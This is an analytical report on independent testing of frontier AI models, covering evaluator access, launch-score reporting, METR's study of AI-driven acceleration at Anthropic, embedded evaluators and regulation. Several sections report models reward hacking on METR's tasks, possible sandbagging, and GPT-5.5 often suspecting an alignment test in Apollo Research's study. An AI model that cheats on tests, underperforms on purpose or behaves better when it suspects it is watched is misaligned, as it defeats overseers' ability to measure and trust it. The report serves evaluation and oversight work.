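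The International Network also tells evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published score, and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a faulty connection to the model. But an evaluator might keep adjusting its set-up until the scores agree and then stop looking for faults, in which case the two scores would no longer be independent. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing both their first result and the corrected one, with an explanation of the fault.

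The three organisations also have to balance openness against secrecy. ISED recommends publishing as much as possible but keeping a large part of the test questions private. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work, which they can do without publishing the questions. For a private benchmark, an evaluator could publish everything in the table except the logs and let a trusted outsider read those.

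OpenAI's launch page for Astra does not fully follow the advice OpenAI gave outside evaluators three months earlier. The page states that each score is the best Astra achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and footnotes describe the harness or prompt for a few tests. But for most benchmarks, it gives no token budget or number of attempts. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card, the longer technical document, did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

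Developers should also report details that outside evaluators may not know, most importantly whether customers can use the tested model with the same settings. In one version of the Astra page, OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level it did not sell. Either score could be useful, but readers need to know which one describes the product.

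A developer should also publish the score at each level of reasoning effort, because reporting only the maximum can make a lucky run look like the model's normal performance. If an independent body has a standard harness, the developer should show the model's score with that harness beside its own best result. When it changes a published score, it should keep the old figure on the page, with the date and reason for the change.

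None of this would take much space. For o3, OpenAI could have written that it had tested a preview and might change the model before release, and that the 25% came from 180 problems. It could also have reported how many tokens and attempts the model used on each problem, and put the lower score from its own results next to the 25%. People who read that in December 2024 would not have been very surprised by Epoch AI's score of 10% in April.

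## What do evaluators need from developers, and can they stay independent?

OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion over o3 with a few extra sentences, but no outsider knew enough to write them. Evaluators depend on developers for this kind of information and for access to the models, and developers can attach conditions to both.

### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but most of the errors it discusses can affect any capability score.

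Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. It can include the model's raw reasoning and special versions of the model, such as one the developer hasn't trained to refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples). White-box access adds full use of the activations, the numbers a model computes internally.

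The table sets out roughly what each kind of access adds.

| Access | Error it can help an evaluator detect |
|---|---|
| Public interface | A published score that customers can't reproduce |
| Access before release | A change in the model between the test and the launch, if the evaluator tests both versions |
| Version without refusals | Zeros for tasks the model declined but could have done |
| Reasoning traces | Reward hacking, and signs of sandbagging |
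| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | Bad luck in a small sample, and abilities that ordinary prompts don't draw out |
| Activations | Sandbagging that doesn't show in the written reasoning |
| Internal results and staff | Faults in the evaluator's set-up, and progress in models the company hasn't released |

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to give each possible answer. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask about 84 times to estimate that chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities would need to ask only once. Probabilities help less when a model reasons first, because its answer depends on the line of reasoning it happened to follow, so the evaluator would still need to ask several times.

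A developer's internal results are useful to an evaluator even when the developer shares very little of them. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. This kind of confirmation can reassure an evaluator that its harness wasn't badly broken, although the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests but will struggle to build new ones or rerun a test after finding a fault, such as the bug that left GPT-5 on medium effort in Epoch AI's first run. With a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing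 the model and release something different from what the evaluator tested.

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. The lowest gives evaluators 20 business days with a model that doesn't refuse requests, and lets them see its reasoning. The Sonnet 4.5 tests were too short to meet even that level. They think companies could already provide the middle level, which adds fine-tuning and token probabilities. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

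Open models are an exception, since anyone can download one and examine its internals without asking the developer. METR's website labels each evaluation as either a partnership or done without company involvement. Of the 15 model evaluations listed, 12 are partnerships, and the other three are of open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has nearly always worked with the developer when evaluating the leading American models.

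### Cheating and deliberate failure

Reward hacking makes a model look more capable than it is, and sandbagging makes it look less capable. An evaluator who sees only which tasks the model passed can't easily detect either.

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it said its evaluation was not robust to sandbagging. If o3 had failed some tasks on purpose, METR might have mistaken this for a lack of ability. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to give early warning, because the most worrying models may also be the best at hiding what they can do.

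METR was in a better position with GPT-5 four months later, because OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning traces and answered an "assurance checklist", presumably about matters METR couldn't observe. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of the reasoning with helping METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. The checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the review's results weren't misleading.

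Reasoning traces can also make a good test score less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. This gave the model a reason to sandbag, or fail on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered 100% of the questions correctly on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. However, in 52% of the reasoning traces, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The figure was 0% in comparison cases without the incentive to fail.

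The scores show that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on this test. But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better, so the result is weaker evidence about tests it doesn't recognise. Apollo could not have learned from the scores whether the model suspected a test. Reasoning traces can help with this, but only if the model writes down what it is doing. Researchers have also looked for sandbagging in the activations of open models, which might reveal what the written reasoning leaves out.

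Reward hacking has had a larger measured effect on scores. METR's first result for GPT-5.4 corresponded to a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successful attempts came from reward hacking. When METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the first figure would have placed the model more than four months too far along the trend.

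With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had deeper access but still could not produce a robust figure. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. A third treatment, which presumably left those attempts out, gave 71 hours. The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, which at the recent rate would be a year and a half of progress.

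More access of the same kind would probably not have settled the matter, because a transcript can show that a model took a shortcut but not whether it could have done the task properly. Evaluators who count the attempt as a failure assume that it couldn't, and those who count it as a success assume that it could. Those who leave it out assume that the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than others of similar length, which is doubtful if models cheat most when they are stuck.

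An evaluator could learn more by closing the shortcut and running the same tasks again. If the model then solved most of the tasks it had cheated on, the higher figures would be closer to the truth. This takes time and money, and the model might find another shortcut. METR considers the figure of 270 hours unreliable in any case, so a rerun would not have made it usable.

### Models that outsiders can't run

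All these tests covered models that companies had released or were about to release. Companies also keep some models internal, and some of these are stronger than any publicly available model.

In August 2026 Anthropic described one of them, which it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic found it noticeably better for many internal tasks, and staff were using it heavily alongside Mythos 5. The company had no plan to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell.

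The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned about in its study of the company. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. An outsider who tested every Claude model on sale in October would not have tested any of these three.

The size of the gap depends on how long a company holds a model back. If time horizons double every four months, a company that holds its models back for three months would have internal models with a time horizon about 1.7 times as long as that of its public ones. The gap hardly matters to customers, who can't buy the internal models, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the company's researchers will be using the strongest model they have.

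Including unreleased models can also change how the trend looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, one could say that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks that explanation no longer holds once the internal models are added, and that the data then look more like a lasting acceleration.

Anthropic had already estimated, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, so the extra models are more useful as evidence that the faster pace has continued than as a correction to Anthropic's estimate.

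### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which they could not have learned by testing a single model.

Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, and historical data on how efficiently it trains models. They also saw figures for computing, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance. Two Anthropic researchers met with them often and collected data for them. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some subjects for the same reason.

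One of the two main estimates in METR's text, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

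The second is a judgement based on all the evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project now believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and they still disagree.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judgement was partly based on the index. The index is also Anthropic's own adaptation of a scale, which the company applied to its own models. METR analysed the resulting scores, so this part of the study is more like an audit of self-reported scores than an independent benchmark.

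METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher than in those years, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR says it could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

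METR's conclusions also leave open why a doubling at Anthropic doesn't obviously show up in Epoch AI's trend, which fits a single growth rate to the best public models from all companies since late 2024. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or the extra progress may be mostly in models that Epoch AI can't test.

**How much of the speed-up comes from AI?** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks AI probably explains most of the current acceleration, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as roughly 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. AI's contribution is harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because ruling out faster compute growth still leaves other explanations, such as better ideas or more staff. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

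The most striking but least reliable evidence for AI's contribution comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. Then:

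overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / 12)

If p is 55%, the overall speed-up is about 2. But both p and the true figure behind the 12 could be almost anything, so the polls don't confirm METR's estimate either. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median person thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, and METR has doubts about even that result.

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. These changes suggest that a shorter study, or one with less access, might have reached a different conclusion.

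METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, since research usually gets harder as it goes on and depends on growth in computing, but what they saw inside the company changed their minds. Mowshowitz was much less surprised, noting that Anthropic's own document for Opus 5.5 had six weeks earlier put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anyone who trusted the company's figure already knew roughly what METR found, so the study is mainly useful to people who had good reason not to take the company's word.

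### What Anthropic removed and how it replied

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version has extensive removals, including METR's analysis of possible limits on progress. METR added a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says this table and the notes in the text cover every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

Readers therefore know what sort of evidence is missing, but can't judge how strong it is. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. The removals do more harm in this case because the conclusion depends heavily on who read the evidence. If the evidence had been clear, another expert would probably have reached the same conclusion. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far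 more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, who replied for Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the removals on both commercial and safety grounds. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

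The second part of that promise matters because the policy sets a threshold at double the expected rate of progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and its range extends well to either side, so the public data can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence that might establish this.

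METR caught one discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. It read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other unpublished data. The broadcaster KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Even with the details removed, the finding is useful because many people would otherwise have relied on the public report.

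### What access costs the evaluator

In 2025, Epoch AI considered testing models before their release. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, saw a chance to gain expertise and work closely with AI companies, but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned. Epoch AI exists to inform the public, so it would gain little from findings it couldn't publish. It had also recently dealt with such agreements on FrontierMath.

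Other evaluators have accepted different terms for different amounts of access:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation's tests | The model's answers and moves on its puzzles | Nothing, under the foundation's policy |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Special version, raw reasoning, harness guide | OpenAI had to approve the post |
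| METR's study of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Tools and systems like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Customer data, privileged information, some details of model design |

In the first three arrangements, evaluators with more access had less freedom to publish what they saw. This is partly reasonable, because a company's training data, unlike a puzzle score, may contain many trade secrets, but it can make the best-informed evaluators the hardest to check.

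The ARC Prize Foundation has the clearest rule on timing, its 30-day limit on publishing results. For a model already on sale, the 30 days run from the end of the test, which stops a company from withholding a bad score until customers have lost interest. The foundation signs confidentiality agreements with developers, but it also uses them to protect its own test questions.

The foundation's policy does much less for models that never go on sale. If the foundation tested a model like Anthropic's Model 2 and the company then decided not to release it, the 30 days would never begin. The foundation could still publish if its agreement with the company allowed it, but the policy wouldn't require it to. Adding a second deadline that runs from the end of the test, whether or not the model is released, would close this gap, but companies might respond by offering fewer unreleased models for testing.

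The fourth and newest arrangement differs from the others. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. According to CNA, the employees can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. McCandlish says this is separate from the study of Anthropic's research, which began earlier.

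On paper, these terms are much better for readers than the November study's. They limit removals to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model design. CNA's list doesn't include the risk of helping competitors, which Anthropic gave as a reason for the November removals. The list may not be complete, though, and "model architecture" could cover a lot if Anthropic's lawyers read it broadly. The first report from the six will show more about the arrangement than the announcement did, especially if they want to publish something about the causes of the speed-up.

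### Would METR publish something that Anthropic disliked?

A written right to publish is less useful if an evaluator is afraid to use it. METR has no fees to lose, but it could protect its access to models without suppressing any findings, in ways readers couldn't notice, such as by choosing a milder word or not asking a question that would annoy the company.

METR's record so far is encouraging. In May 2026, for example, it wrote a critical review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. Anthropic evidently planned to revise the report, because METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for expected changes. METR also wrote a review of the report as it stood on 27 April and explained the main differences between the two, so readers can see what METR objected to before the company made its changes. Five months after that criticism, Anthropic gave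 METR more access.

The November study is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic may have welcomed its main finding. KSL reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. Some investors would be pleased to hear from a respected outsider that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Others might worry about regulation, and the finding was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year in anticipation of faster progress, so the timing may be a coincidence. METR's remark that the August report understated the acceleration is better evidence of independence, since a company has no obvious reason to want that published.

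METR is also a special case because it has protection that a small evaluator lacks. It is well known, Amodei has publicly named it as a suitable evaluator, and a company that shut it out would have to explain why. Outsiders also see only the disagreements that led to published criticism.

Working inside a company can also weaken evaluators' independence gradually. The six METR employees will share offices with the people whose work they assess, and may come to see the company's problems as its staff do. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to rotate assessors would help, but it would replace people who have learned how the company works. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who moves between companies may also unintentionally carry one developer's methods to another.

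METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. This could weaken developers' control over timing, because an evaluator on a regular schedule doesn't have to finish in the week before a launch. The evaluator could also include models that the company doesn't plan to sell. Companies could still decline to take part, but they would be conspicuous beside those that agreed.

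The removals from the November study are harder to deal with, because Anthropic may be right that some of the evidence would help its competitors. A second outside group could partly solve this by reading the full 100 pages and stating publicly whether it draws the same conclusions. If it kept the details confidential, competitors would learn no more than they do from METR's own summary. METR's staff disagreed about what the evidence meant, so the second group could well reach different conclusions.

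Anthropic could also agree to release the evidence after a fixed period. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be less useful to leading competitors in 2028, though slower developers might still learn from them. Forecasters would get the evidence too late for this year's predictions, but they could check whether METR had interpreted it well and decide how much to trust its next report.

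## Should developers' cooperation be voluntary or required?

METR could study Anthropic's research only because the company agreed to it. Governments could require such cooperation, but they would first have to decide what developers must provide. An evaluator needs little more to run a benchmark than access to the model, enough time, and a promise that the developer won't keep the questions, but it may need training data, internal records and interviews with staff to audit a company's safety practices. Most recent proposals and pledges are about audits, so they would help benchmarking less than they seem to.

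### The case for leaving it to developers

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a report on outside assessment. The Forum wants developers to use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful result. Outsiders might only check a few of the developer's results for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but might also design their own tests for a model close to one.

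The reasons are mostly practical. Few organisations can do this work well, and a rule that treated every model alike would make them spend time on models that pose little risk. The field has no agreed technical standards, so two assessors may design tests whose results can't be compared. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which may be trade secrets. The Forum therefore wants assessors to get only the information they need, and to show first that they can protect it.

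Voluntary cooperation has already produced useful measurements. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside testing of GPT-5 included METR's time-horizon test.

The weakness of this position is that developers decide what is appropriate, even when they expect a bad result. The Forum's report also does not cover general performance tests, so it does not justify companies grading their own models for a launch.

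### Outside auditors for launch scores

A May 2026 proposal would have an outside auditor run every benchmark that a company quotes when it launches a model. At least a week before the launch, the company would give the auditor access to a nearly final version and say which benchmarks it wanted run. The auditor would use a standard harness, also use the company's own harness if the company asked, and publish all the results on launch day. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, and no auditor would depend on a single funder.

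This would stop companies from changing their set-up between launches, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. A week is probably long enough to run existing tests, though not to investigate many faults. The auditor would also have trouble proving that it had tested the version customers later got, which was part of the problem with o3. A bigger gap is that the company chooses the benchmarks and can leave out the ones its model does badly on. The auditor could fix this by running the same core set on every model.

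Companies could also give the auditor their internal benchmarks to run on rival models. Readers could then compare models, instead of seeing one company's score for its own product. But the questions would pass through the rivals' servers, so the benchmark's owner would have to trust its competitors not to store them.

The proposal relies first on competition. Its model is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers don't have to take part. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. If one AI company accepted outside testing, any that refused would look evasive. Governments and large firms could add pressure by buying only models with scores from independently run tests.

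The comparison with cars works best for AI models already on sale. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so a reluctant AI company can avoid testing more easily than a reluctant carmaker.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine whole companies, using confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many relevant details secret and interpreting them takes expertise.

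They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting what the company says. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers near the leading edge. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

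Two of their recommendations would also help with capability scores. Auditors should choose their own measures rather than confirm the company's, and a finding should expire when the conditions behind it change. A score would then lapse automatically once the developer retrained the model, so people couldn't keep quoting it for months.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI. Some of these organizations would gain work if audits became normal. Brundage and colleagues are also among the people who know best what current access leaves out. They accept that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and want a body with government-approved standards that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals.

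### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any. The code covers capabilities and safeguards only as they relate to those risks. Signatories send full reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary.

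Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can use these powers if a company's documents aren't enough to tell whether the company has complied, or to investigate serious risks. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds.

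American states rely more on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model and to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any. California added a law on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. An auditor can establish that a company followed its safety plan without producing any new capability scores, so forecasters may learn little from audits unless the auditors also test models and publish the results.

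The federal government has only a voluntary accord, which leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On that reading, the accord covers safety practice, not capability measurement. Because it is voluntary, nobody can use it to make a company publish a result.

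### What happened to the September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

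Anthropic settled on three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first.

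Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

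OpenAI took longer and offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors, whose work and limits differ:

| Assessor | What it will examine | One limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | It can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
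| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have access for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied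 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

That is a fair defence of a pilot, and Transluce has agreed with OpenAI that it intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The assessors have also won the useful right to explain the limits of their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right. But these terms are much weaker than what Altman promised in September, and nobody could hold him to the promise.

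The programme will also do little for anyone tracking capabilities, because its first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. Transluce will work with at least one internal OpenAI model, but the public won't learn how that model performed. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls this an excellent sign. OpenAI released more than the law required, but the data are still self-reported.

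Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other staff may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators. A company can't easily remove that fear by promising to cooperate, but a law protecting employees who speak to approved evaluators might.

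### Would compulsion produce better measurements?

Opponents of a legal requirement expect that it would lead companies to do only the minimum and that the tests would go out of date. Supporters expect that it would hold every company to the same terms, including those that would rather not take part. Few binding rules have been in force for long, so there is little evidence for either view.

One case suggests that a written standard isn't enough without enforcement. Anthropic had signed the EU code before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with the model instead of the 20 business days in the code. The Commission couldn't fine anyone at the time. It has been able to since August 2026, so how long evaluators get with models released after that will be better evidence of whether a requirement works.

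The worry about minimal compliance also has some support. No law required Anthropic to let METR's team in, and a company that only wanted to satisfy a regulator would have offered less. If a law set a lower standard, companies might stop there. But the same pledge led to much weaker terms at OpenAI, and a legal minimum wouldn't prevent Anthropic from offering more. Companies would still have to consider customers, investors and courts. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week that the company's new programme made the news, so OpenAI was under considerable pressure even though its cooperation was voluntary.

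The objection about outdated tests is much stronger. The best models saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 within fourteen months. Suppose a legislature had to choose tasks now for audits that begin in January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be more than nine times as long by then, and the tasks may no longer distinguish leading models from one another. Developers would also have over a year to train for a fixed test.

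The need to replace tests over time is a reason to keep particular tests out of the law, but not a reason against requiring access. A law could require developers to give approved evaluators access to a model for a set number of days, to store none of the evaluators' questions, and to let them publish their scores. The evaluators could then replace their tests as often as they liked. Euro NCAP has revised its car safety tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. The same rule would be sensible for AI scores.

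The law would also have to say when the duty begins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. A duty that began only at release would also miss the models that matter most to forecasters, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The duty could instead begin once a company's staff had used a model for, say, three months. Companies would correctly object that this reveals their progress to competitors, but the tests are meant to make that progress public. Publishing the score without the model's design would limit the damage.

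### Too few evaluators, and the risk of leaks

Whatever a law required, evaluators would have to do the testing, and the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows that they are already stretched. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which have worse judgement than people. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident.

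METR, the best-known evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is probably not its main limit. Skilled people are harder to find than money, and the two largest customers already draw on the same small group. If many companies suddenly needed an auditor, they would probably turn to large consulting firms, which often have other business with them, as Accenture does with Anthropic. This problem is a good argument for phasing in compulsory audits, starting with the leading companies, but a weaker argument against compulsory access for benchmarks, because running them is mostly automated.

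An auditor inside a company may learn things that a rival would pay for. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. These security precautions seem reasonable, but they would be harder to maintain if the law gave dozens of auditors the same access.

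An evaluator who runs a benchmark through an API sees only the model's answers, so there is less to leak. The main danger is that someone steals the key that gives access to the model. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. That key was for models anyone could already buy access to. A key to an unreleased model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests would be far more valuable to a criminal. A law could therefore give many evaluators access to the ordinary version of a model and let only a few use the unrestricted version, on the developer's premises and equipment.
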